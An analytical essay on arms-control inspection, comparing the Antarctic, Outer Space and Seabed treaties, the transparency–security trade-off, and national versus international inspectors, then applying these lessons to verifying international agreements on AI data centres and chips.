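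The Outer Space Treaty gives some support to the cynical view that rival states accepted inspection only where there was nothing to inspect. Two days before signing it, the Soviet Union tested a weapon designed to carry a nuclear warhead partway around the Earth in orbit. The treaty's right to visit applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where no state yet had a base, so it did not cover such a weapon.

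### Frozen claims and equal access

Inspection at home could threaten a government's authority as well as its secrets. In 1963, American officials studying the Soviet position thought Soviet leaders worried most that inspectors would find targets for missiles. They thought the leaders also fundamentally objected to any outside authority on Soviet territory that they did not directly control.

That objection did not apply in Antarctica, where the Soviet Union had stations but no territorial claim. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that three of the four active Soviet bases stood on land that Australia claimed, and that neither superpower recognised anyone's claim. An American who inspected the Soviet station at Mirny would therefore not be entering Soviet territory.

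Open access was a bigger concession for the seven governments with territorial claims. A government can normally decide who enters its territory, but here foreign inspectors could come whenever they liked. Freezing the claims let the seven agree to this without admitting that the land was not theirs. In return, they could check on places they could not police. CSIS explains that they insisted on the ban on military activity because they could not administer the land they claimed and did not want anyone to use it to threaten their homelands.

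The United States had to give up its ambition to claim territory in Antarctica. Muntean describes two decades in which it quietly took steps that could have supported a claim. In 1958 Eisenhower decided instead that it was in the country's interest to keep Antarctica free of military activity and open to scientists from everywhere. But at a Senate hearing on the treaty in June 1960, several members of Congress wanted to delay ratification and claim territory, according to a press report from Washington in a New Zealand newspaper. Witnesses called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union.

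Frozen territorial claims cannot fully explain why rival states accepted inspection. Nobody had sovereignty over the deep seabed either, yet the Seabed Treaty gives the weakest inspection rights of the three. And in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections on their own territory.

Equal rights alone explain even less. In the test-ban talks, both sides proposed quotas that would have applied equally to their territories, but they still failed to agree. How much each side would reveal mattered more, and inspections at home would have revealed more about the secretive Soviet Union than about the United States. In Antarctica, both countries had several stations and shared their research results, so the same right exposed them about equally.

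### What Moscow stood to gain

The evidence on Soviet motives is thin because few records of the government's internal discussions are available, but it suggests that Moscow wanted a say in Antarctica and considered inspection a minor concession in return. In June 1950 it had told other governments that it would not recognise any settlement for Antarctica made without Soviet participation.

By 1958 the Soviet Union had stations in Antarctica. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about inviting the Soviets to the treaty talks, but Eisenhower sided with the State Department. Muntean quotes the argument for an invitation: "Failure to invite them would not cause them to leave." The treaty then gave the Soviet Union an equal voice in a body that decides by consensus, let it keep its stations, and barred the United States from building military bases nearby.

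Beck, a historian of Antarctic politics, quotes the judgement that the parties gained little from the Antarctic Treaty but stood to lose enough without it to make it worthwhile. Without the treaty, Moscow might have faced American bases in Antarctica, or a deal among the states with territorial claims there that excluded the Soviet Union.

The chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, wrote in 1960 that the conference had met in "favourable conditions". Beck points to the scientific cooperation of the International Geophysical Year, progress in the nuclear talks at Geneva and Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. These help explain the timing, but Soviet support for the treaty continued after relations worsened. The Soviet Union ratified it in November 1960, six months after shooting down an American U-2 spy plane.

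The Soviet Union accepted very open inspection where it had little to lose, which also counts against the idea that it rejected inspection elsewhere out of ideology or habit.

### Did Washington want a precedent?

Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the inspection rules would protect the parties against violations. According to CSIS, he said they should also prove "a valuable source of practical experience in the detailed processes of ...". He hoped that wider agreements with Moscow would follow.

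A New Zealand newspaper editorial of 21 June 1960 described the Antarctic Treaty as the world's first international system of arms inspection. It said that, until recently, people had applauded the system as a possible forerunner of worldwide disarmament machinery.

Phleger had good reason to stress these benefits, because the hearing opened on 14 June, six weeks after the U-2 incident, and he had to answer critics who thought the treaty gave the Soviet Union too much. The US government had first treated Antarctica as a special case, but Musto's *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019) finds that several officials involved in the talks soon thought its arms control might be useful elsewhere. So the hope for a precedent was probably genuine, but it does not seem to have been the original reason for the treaty.

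Eisenhower was vaguer than Phleger. He said in his statement on the treaty that "a system of inspection" would assure peaceful use, but what he called an "inspiring example" for the world was the twelve countries' spirit of cooperation, not their inspection rules.

The hope of setting a precedent for inspection also cannot explain why Moscow agreed. Moscow wanted to keep inspectors out of Soviet territory, so it had reason to avoid such a precedent, unless it thought Antarctica was too different to serve as one.

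### Why secrets can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman offer a general theory that helps sort out these explanations. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing on limits that left neither side weaker. They rarely do so, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. But a state can show that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states refuse inspection.

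Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection creates a transparency–security trade-off because inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone looking for banned missiles at a military base may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. In the basic version, the promise can hold if:

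δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- **λ** is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon.
- **τ** is the chance that monitoring catches secret work that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the total value that the agreement creates for the two sides by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- **G** is how much better off a cheater would be with the new weapon than if its rival caught and punished it.
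- **k** is the cost of the secret work.
- **δ** is a number below 1 that makes future gains count for less than present ones.

The left side of the formula is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying, multiplied by the chance that a cheater would lose it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes cheating easier to deter.

An agreement also requires that the monitoring not be too intrusive. The more inspectors see, the better the inspecting state can expect to do in a war or an arms race. If they see enough, that state would gain more by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the agreement. The host can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the host can safely allow, the two states cannot reach an agreement.

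Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection exposed no useful secrets, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough to sustain an agreement, even when one state could build a decisive weapon quickly. With good enough monitoring, that state's rival would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both sides would save money as long as they complied.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing international inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, including his palaces and the sites of the security office that protected him. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to remove him from power and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

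The theory also fits the years between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count without entering a shipyard. They did not limit aircraft or armies, where limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard".

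These cases show that governments worried about secrets, but it is harder to tell how often secrecy decided the outcome, because a government that dislikes an agreement can claim to fear espionage as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman also leave out the cost of running inspections, which they consider negligible next to the cost of arming. That is usually fair, but in Antarctica the cost of transport strongly affects how often states inspect.

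### The same inspection in two places

An example with invented numbers shows how the same inspection can work in Antarctica and fail at a missile factory. Suppose an agreement not to build a certain missile saves each side 50 points. A state that cheats undetected gains another 20. If inspectors find the missile, the agreement ends and the cheater loses whatever the agreement was worth to it.

Inspectors may go anywhere on a site and have a 60 percent chance of finding a hidden missile. At an Antarctic station, they also see a few things the host would rather keep private, which reduces the agreement's value to the host by 2 points, to 48. If the host cheats, it has a 40 percent chance of gaining 20 points and a 60 percent chance of losing 48. It would lose about 21 points on average, so it does better to comply.

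The same inspectors then visit a factory that also makes lawful missiles. They are just as likely to find a banned missile, but they also learn how accurate the lawful ones are, how fast the factory can build them and where a bomb would do the most damage. The host loses 80 points by revealing this, more than the 50 it saves, so it refuses the agreement even if it never meant to cheat.

The host could offer to let inspectors watch from outside the factory gate. They would learn much less, but would have only a 10 percent chance of noticing a banned missile. The host would then gain from cheating, so the other side would refuse. A sensor at the gate that could distinguish banned missiles from lawful ones might satisfy both sides.

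| Inspection (all numbers invented) | Chance of finding a banned missile | Cost of exposed secrets | Value of agreement to host | Average gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full access to an Antarctic station** | 60% | 2 | 48 | −20.8 | Both accept |
| **Full access to a missile factory** | 60% | 80 | −30 | Not relevant | Host refuses |
| **Watching from outside the gate** | 10% | 10 | 40 | +14 | Other side refuses |
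| **Sensor at the gate** | 50% | 10 | 40 | −10 | Both accept |

Inspection does not have to be very reliable to deter cheating in this example. In Antarctica, a chance of detection above about 29 percent (20 / (20 + 48)) would be enough. At the factory gate, the chance would have to be above a third.

In the example, exposing secrets does a fixed amount of harm to the host. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm depends on what the inspecting state could do with the secrets, so revealing the same secret to an enemy would do more harm than revealing it to a friend.

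### When civilian and military equipment look alike

The type of technology affects both how likely inspectors are to find a violation and how much harm exposing secrets would do. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties determine how much this hinders arms control.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. A warship is hard to mistake for a cargo ship, but a net for clearing space debris looks much like a weapon for capturing satellites. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

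Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Ships, for example, have many more uses than long-range rockets. An inspector who enters a shipyard to check one battleship may learn about many other vessels, so the more integrated a technology is, the more secrets a state risks revealing when it accepts inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe looked at 24 military technologies and found four patterns:

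| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: needs intensive inspection, which states can often accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of hard-to-distinguish equipment and many uses a "dead zone", because checking requires close inspection, which reveals too much. One of their examples is the failed Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. The boundaries between the four groups are also inexact, because they had to use judgement when a technology was easy to distinguish in one respect and hard in another.

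States might accept closer inspection of a satellite antenna at a remote Antarctic station than of one at home. Such antennas have many military and civilian uses, but an inspector at the station will find few other military secrets nearby. That advantage disappears if inspectors also need records from a data centre or a defence ministry on another continent.

The scope of a ban also matters. Under a complete ban on weapons, which Antarctica has but the seabed does not, inspectors don't have to tell banned weapons from lawful ones, and the host has no lawful weapons to keep secret.

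### Do the three treaties fit?

Antarctica fits the theory well. Inspectors who reached a military base would probably have recognised it, and they would have seen few secrets that states were entitled to keep, so states gave up little by allowing inspection.

On the seabed, by contrast, the United States had secret sensors for tracking submarines, and inspectors looking for nuclear weapons might have found them. Moscow, which usually resisted inspection, proposed open access, and Washington, which usually wanted inspection, refused. This reversal makes sense if each government was protecting its own secrets.

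Entering an installation on the deep seabed was dangerous, and this technical difficulty is a serious alternative explanation. But it does not explain why the United States also insisted on keeping lawful activities there secret.

Secrecy is the best explanation for the refusal of entry, although the depth of the water gave Washington an argument it could use in public. Coastal states' rights do not explain the refusal very well either, because Canada and India wanted more intrusive checks than the superpowers did, provided that coastal states had some control over them.

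The Moon is harder to explain. Neither superpower had a base there in 1966, so under the theory we would expect access at least as open as in Antarctica, but the inspection right is weaker. Concern for astronauts' safety explains some of the difference.

Bargaining over tracking stations also played a part. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to them in exchange for the weaker wording on visits. It had also realised that equal access might let the United States put stations on Soviet soil. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam. Either government may also have been thinking of secrets it would later have on the Moon.

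Three treaties are too few to show which explanation is right. They differ in date, place, technology and the scope of the ban, so several causes could produce the same pattern. The negotiating papers are better evidence because they show what officials worried about. However, far more American papers are available than Soviet ones.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the test-ban talks had stalled over how many inspections each superpower would allow at home. Moscow offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article about verifying limits on AI, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had to decide how much uncertainty it would accept.

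A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Kuznetsov that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Kuznetsov had negotiated the Antarctic Treaty for Moscow, so inexperience with inspection clauses was not the problem.

Secrecy explains why Moscow wanted few inspections, but it less easily explains why the talks stalled when Moscow offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. If the Soviet Union could tolerate three visits, four more would probably not have done serious harm to its security. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, which could have mattered more for Soviet secrecy than the number of visits.

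Domestic politics may better explain the dispute over numbers. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence alone cannot determine how much checking is adequate. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be as a way to cheat. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, then argue that no agreement was safe.

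Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is a serious obstacle only because inspections expose secrets. If they didn't, each government could accept whatever level of inspection the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded. Their reply accounts for sincere sceptics, but not for people who oppose an agreement for other reasons and will ask for more whenever their demands are met.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which Washington had insisted on inspections on Soviet territory. The three governments could agree to ban the other tests because they could check compliance from outside each other's territory.

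### Did the precedent work?

The Antarctic precedent had some influence on agreements about other remote places, but there is little sign that it helped inspectors enter the Soviet Union. American drafters copied the Antarctic Treaty's wording for the Moon but could not keep all of it. Musto finds that later arms control proposals took broad inspiration from the treaty, but that differences between regions limited how much of it they could adapt.

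For a long time, the superpowers relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check limits on their own weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference mainly to satellites, which had become good enough to count launchers without anyone entering a base.

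The Soviet Union first accepted intrusive inspection on its territory in the late 1980s. A 1986 European security agreement, signed in Stockholm, allowed inspections of military activities, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned a class of land-based missiles that travelled on mobile launchers. Because each side could move these missiles at night and hide them from satellites, the other needed inspectors on the ground.

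At first the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which sounded much like the Antarctic rule. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn in the United States about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended giving up inspections altogether.

The two sides eventually agreed on inspections of specified sites and permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant made a lawful missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked the same as the banned SS-20's. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could check the size of the second stage through the missile's container, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving the plant without learning much else about it.

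Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much harm inspection would do. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders decided that the armed forces were resisting inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence. They thought inspections might embarrass the generals but would not do much to help the United States in a war.

Vaynman's later work suggests another reason for the change. In her 2026 book, she argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the failed INF talks and the successful ones. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about secrets, because it was Gorbachev's government that reassessed the risk.

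By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering to let inspectors inside its missile factories, though the United States did not want to give the same access in return. The Soviet Union had by then admitted inspectors to its Antarctic stations for more than 20 years. Those uneventful visits may have made inspection seem less alarming, but new leaders and better technology explain its new openness more directly.

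## Should inspectors be national observers or international staff?

National observers, who are citizens of the inspecting state and report to its government, suit agreements between a few rivals that each have the means to inspect and do not want to rely on anyone else. International staff, who belong to a standing inspectorate and work for a treaty organisation rather than any one state, suit agreements with many members, most of which could never run inspections alone.

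The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties all let states do their own checking. The two best-known international inspectorates belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| | Antarctic national observers | Nuclear and chemical inspectorates |
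|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the target** | The inspecting state | Usually the inspectorate; a member state if it is accusing another of using or hiding chemical weapons |
| **Who pays** | The inspecting state | Mostly the members together, through a shared budget |
| **Who sees the raw findings** | The inspecting government | The inspectorate's staff; members mainly get conclusions |
| **Who believes the result** | Mostly governments that already trust the inspecting state | More governments, but often not the accused or its allies |
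| **Who can block a visit** | Only the host, by breaking the treaty | The host, and in some cases the organisation's governing body |

A government that sends its own observers gets their raw notes and photographs, which it can compare with its secret intelligence. It can then publish as much or as little as it likes. The IAEA keeps its detailed measurements confidential, so a government that doubts the agency's conclusion usually cannot repeat the analysis.

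The host also has more influence over international inspectors than over national observers. A state running an Antarctic station cannot control which observers arrive, but the IAEA normally has to ask a state to accept each inspector. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The agency condemned the decision but acknowledged that its agreement with Iran formally allowed it.

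### Why the three treaties left checking to states

The United States wanted Americans to inspect the stations in Antarctica. In its position paper of October 1959, the State Department insisted on a right of inspection "by the U.S.", although it also favoured giving the International Court of Justice compulsory power to settle disputes under the treaty.

The paper does not give a reason. CSIS blames American frustration with multinational inspections in Korea, most likely those of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The armistice of July 1953 created this commission to stop either side from bringing in reinforcements or new weapons, except to replace what had worn out. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, so the commission could split two against two on any disputed question.

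The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea had 20 inspection teams, half of them based at ports, but they did not last long. The United States came to believe that North Korea was rearming out of the inspectors' sight. Many South Koreans wanted the inspectors gone, and in August 1955 a crowd of railway workers and war veterans tried to storm one of their compounds. In June 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South, and those in the North left within days. A year later the United States announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the armistice's ban on new weapons. It sent nuclear-armed missiles and artillery to South Korea in January 1958, less than four months before it invited eleven governments to negotiate over Antarctica.

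American officials could reasonably conclude that if a country cheated, its allies on a mixed commission would protect it. But the United States had also found the inspectors inconvenient because they were an obstacle to its own new weapons.

Moscow was just as suspicious of international staff. In the test-ban talks of March 1961, it demanded that three people run the inspection system instead of a single administrator. One would come from the West, one from the Soviet bloc and one from a neutral country, and all three would have to agree. The following month, Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". Given that attitude and the Korean experience, the superpowers were unlikely to create an inspectorate for the Moon or the seabed.

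The Antarctic Treaty also had no organisation that could employ inspectors. It had no permanent secretariat until 2004. NTI notes that the secretariat, in Buenos Aires, is technical, and that there is still no administrative body to oversee how states carry out the treaty.

### The case for national observers

A state that sends its own observers doesn't need a vote, a shared budget or agreement that anything looks suspicious. It can use secret intelligence to choose a site without showing that intelligence to anyone. Its observers also work for the government that would suffer if they missed something.

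The United States and the Soviet Union relied on national inspectors when they finally opened their own territory, so neither had to doubt its inspectors' loyalty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* how 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. For 13 years, Americans watched what left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

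Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the systems that checked compliance with the INF Treaty and the two START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. In the few known attempts at a serious violation, the other side found out. But Baker is judging whole systems, including satellites and probably spies. INF inspections ended in 2001, and the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of testing a banned missile until 2014, so that discovery cannot be credited to inspectors.

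The method favours rich states, which can afford the transport. Poorer states have to depend on what richer ones choose to inspect and publish.

Other governments also have to decide whether to believe what national observers report. Suppose American observers reported that a Chinese station was receiving data for military satellites, and China denied it. With no neutral finding to consult, many governments would probably side with whichever country they already trusted, so even an honest report might not persuade any government that didn't already trust the United States.

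Iraq shows why a neutral finding can be valuable. In early 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons programmes. International inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002, and the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Many governments believed the inspectors, but the United States invaded anyway. American search teams later confirmed that the IAEA was right.

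### Joint teams, and observers the Meeting could appoint

Countries can share the work of an Antarctic inspection while each keeps its own right to inspect. In February 2005, for example, observers from Britain, Peru and Australia travelled together on a Royal Navy icebreaker. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, they inspected 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites. The stations belonged to 11 countries, including Britain, so the Peruvian and Australian observers could inspect British stations even though they were travelling on a British ship.

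South Africa told the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's contact group in 2017 that joint inspections can make findings more objective. How much they do so depends on who is on the team, since inspectors from three close allies will not convince a rival much more than inspectors from one. Argentina wanted each country to supply a fair share of the observers, instead of one government inviting a single guest. The United States pointed out that planning early enough for more countries to join can conflict with keeping an inspection secret.

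Joint inspections remain voluntary. Britain and Norway insisted that each government decide for itself whether to take part, and the United States did not want the Meeting to favour joint inspections over national ones. A joint team therefore has no more authority than its members have.

Article 14(2)(b) of the 1991 Environmental Protocol also lets the Consultative Meeting itself appoint observers, though the Meeting would first have to establish procedures for their inspections. France noted in 2017 that the Meeting had never used this power, and thought such observers might help to identify the right targets and encourage more countries to take part. The contact group recommended that the Meeting discuss the idea, but no inspection of this kind appears to have taken place since. The Australian and American inspections of 2020, the Australian one of 2023 and the American one of 2026 all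 used national observers.

The clause would suit a country that wants a station checked but cannot get there. It would also give a report more weight, because the observers would be acting for all 29 Consultative Parties. But the Meeting decides by consensus, so a state that wanted to protect its stations could block the procedures or the appointments. Someone would also have to pay for the ships and aircraft. These obstacles probably explain why the clause goes unused better than any legal uncertainty does, especially as governments with the means to inspect can already do so without asking.

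Harding and colleagues recommend an independent inspectorate for Antarctica, with a formal schedule and compulsory follow-up. This would fix the problem of stations that inspectors never visit, but it would need the agreement of governments that have already objected to reporting on whether they followed inspectors' advice. The Lowy Institute's more modest proposal, for more joint inspections and a regular, planned programme, could start with a few willing states.

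### What 99 treaty provisions suggest

States usually inspect one another directly when a treaty has two parties, and turn to institutions more often when it has many. The evidence comes from *Who Watches?*, in which Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues compare 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. They used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The counts below are derived from their figures.

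| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **The parties' own inspectors** | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| **An institution's inspectors** | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
| **Total mechanisms** | 61 | 38 |

Of the 18 institutional mechanisms in multilateral agreements, ten use a body that the agreement created and eight use an outside body. The Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties are multilateral but rely mainly on the parties' own checks, which is less unusual than the big, well-known inspectorates might suggest.

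The database records who inspects under each mechanism, what the check is for and what access the inspectors get. Inspectors from institutions tend to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other more often examine particular items closely, such as a missile. Antarctica is an exception, because national observers there may go anywhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also find that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight or nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

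The difficulty of coordination is one reason the members of a large treaty might want a central inspection staff. Two states have only one relationship to manage, but the 29 Consultative Parties to the Antarctic Treaty make 406 possible pairs, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention make more than 18,000. However, Antarctica shows that not every pair has to inspect each other, because one state can visit a station and send its report to everyone.

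The number of parties may not be the cause. Most of the bilateral mechanisms probably come from American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on their own nuclear weapons. The 95 percent figure may therefore describe one unusual pair of rivals more than bilateral treaties in general. A single detailed treaty can also contribute many mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms reflect far fewer independent decisions.

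A challenge inspection is one that a party demands because it suspects another of a specific violation. Institutions are responsible for nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the database, or 69 percent, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. That is plausible, but 13 is a small number of cases, and if researchers had coded two of the nine differently, the share would fall to 54 percent. The 13 are also powers written into treaties, not inspections that took place. Governments may also give these powers to an institution because they want someone to filter accusations.

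Both analyses came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 people worked with the data. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, though both use 99 mechanisms and get the same percentages. Neither group explains the difference, but it does not change the results, which are percentages of mechanisms, not of agreements.

### What the inspectorates have managed

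The nuclear and chemical inspectorates work on a far larger scale than Antarctic observers ever have. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That annual figure is nearly eight times the number of inspections that Harding and colleagues counted in Antarctica over five decades, although the two counts measure slightly different things. The OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors.

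Negotiators began to prefer international staff early. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966) compared the two approaches when both were new. It records that in 1965 the drafters of a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America proposed using the IAEA's system, and that an American draft of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons referred to it. Nuclear power was spreading to dozens of countries, and few of them could have sent inspectors to all the others.

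An international inspectorate gives small states much the same assurance as it gives large ones. Its staff return to the same places year after year, so they can notice changes that a one-time visitor would miss. A host may also find it easier to admit an Austrian or a Brazilian who works for an international body than an official from a hostile government.

Baker explains that the IAEA originally concentrated on the facilities states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system in the 1990s with an additional protocol, which makes it politically easier for inspectors to investigate a suspicious site. Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol applies.

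However, the IAEA still relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. Rich states therefore influence where international inspectors look, much as they decide where national observers go. But an international inspectorate can check a tip before anyone treats it as a finding.

The most powerful states have also accepted less inspection by the IAEA than other states have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for equal treatment. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the declared stockpiles of Russia, completed in 2017, and the United States, completed in 2023, so both countries have let international staff into highly sensitive military sites.

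Funding and staffing are lasting weaknesses of international inspectorates. A large contributor can put pressure on an inspectorate by paying late or refusing a bigger budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They also blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment for a loss of experienced people, though the limit does stop inspectors from becoming an entrenched group.

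### Why nobody demands a challenge inspection

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997, even though the treaty's terms make the right a strong one. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a specific site in another member's territory. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours, so a few allies of the accused state cannot block it.

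The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. That gives it about five days to prepare, compared with the 36 hours' warning that American observers gave as a courtesy in Antarctica in 2020. The host can also use managed access, which lets it protect unrelated secrets while inspectors check a fact. For example, it may cover equipment or remove confidential papers.

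Syria was the obvious place to use the right to demand a challenge inspection, because reports of chemical attacks continued for years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not demand these inspections when a great power backs the suspect, as Russia backed Syria. For this reason, they would like an AI treaty to trigger some inspections automatically.

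An accuser has other reasons to hesitate to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors arrive five days later and find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return. Governments seldom explain why they did not make a request, so it is difficult to tell which of these worries matters most.

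The OPCW investigated in Syria by another route, setting up a fact-finding mission in 2014. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks. In January 2023 the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out the 2018 attack on Douma. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but the OPCW had been able to act by majority vote, which the Antarctic Consultative Meeting could not have done.

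The IAEA can also make the accusation itself, so no government has to. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, based partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council but still could not get into the sites. Its international staff had no more power than national observers to force entry.

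Antarctic observers visit stations regularly because their governments do not have to accuse anyone first. IAEA and OPCW staff also make routine visits without an accusation. No government is known to have used the Seabed Treaty's formal steps for dealing with a suspected violation, even though states, rather than an inspectorate, control those steps. Negotiators who want inspections to take place should therefore allow some inspections without an accusation, whether the inspectors work for governments or an international body.

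## What would inspection cost an AI laboratory or data centre?

No matter who employs the inspectors, an AI company would risk fairly little by letting them count the chips in its data centre. Finding out what those chips are computing, or what a finished model can do, is much more intrusive and could expose trade secrets, customers' data, military work and the model itself. By contrast, a full tour of an Antarctic station reveals little a rival could use.

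### What would inspectors need to see?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things governments might want to confirm: where advanced AI chips are, that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and that the results of tests on a model are genuine. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model.

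Scher and Thiergart work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. MIRI therefore has a reason to make an agreement look easy to check, but Scher and Thiergart openly acknowledge in their study what does not work yet.

| Access | What it can help confirm | What the host may give away |
|---|---|---|
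| **Outside the building** | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much power it uses | The location of a secret site |
| **Inside, to count chips** | How many chips it holds, of what type, and whether they stay there | How much computing the country could mobilise; weak points in the building's security |
| **Computing records** | Whether the chips could have carried out a large training run | Research methods, customers' data, military uses |
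| **Tests on a model** | What the model can do | Dangerous abilities, and ways around the model's safeguards |
| **Weights and code** | That the tested model is the one the company uses | The model itself and the methods that produced it |

### Looking from outside and counting chips

Governments can look for data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using satellite images, heat sensors, customs records and estimates of electricity use. A state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its waste heat into a lake or putting it inside a power plant.

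Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is but not what it is computing, because the same chips can do many kinds of work. Harack, Trager and colleagues make this point in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from the University of Oxford.

Inspectors could also count the chips on site. Scher and Thiergart think this could start almost immediately, with inspectors visiting each declared data centre and installing cameras to make sure that no chips left. Harack and colleagues consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that people relying only on their senses would learn anything highly sensitive. They would see the building's layout, the equipment and how it was connected, all of which they would be there to check.

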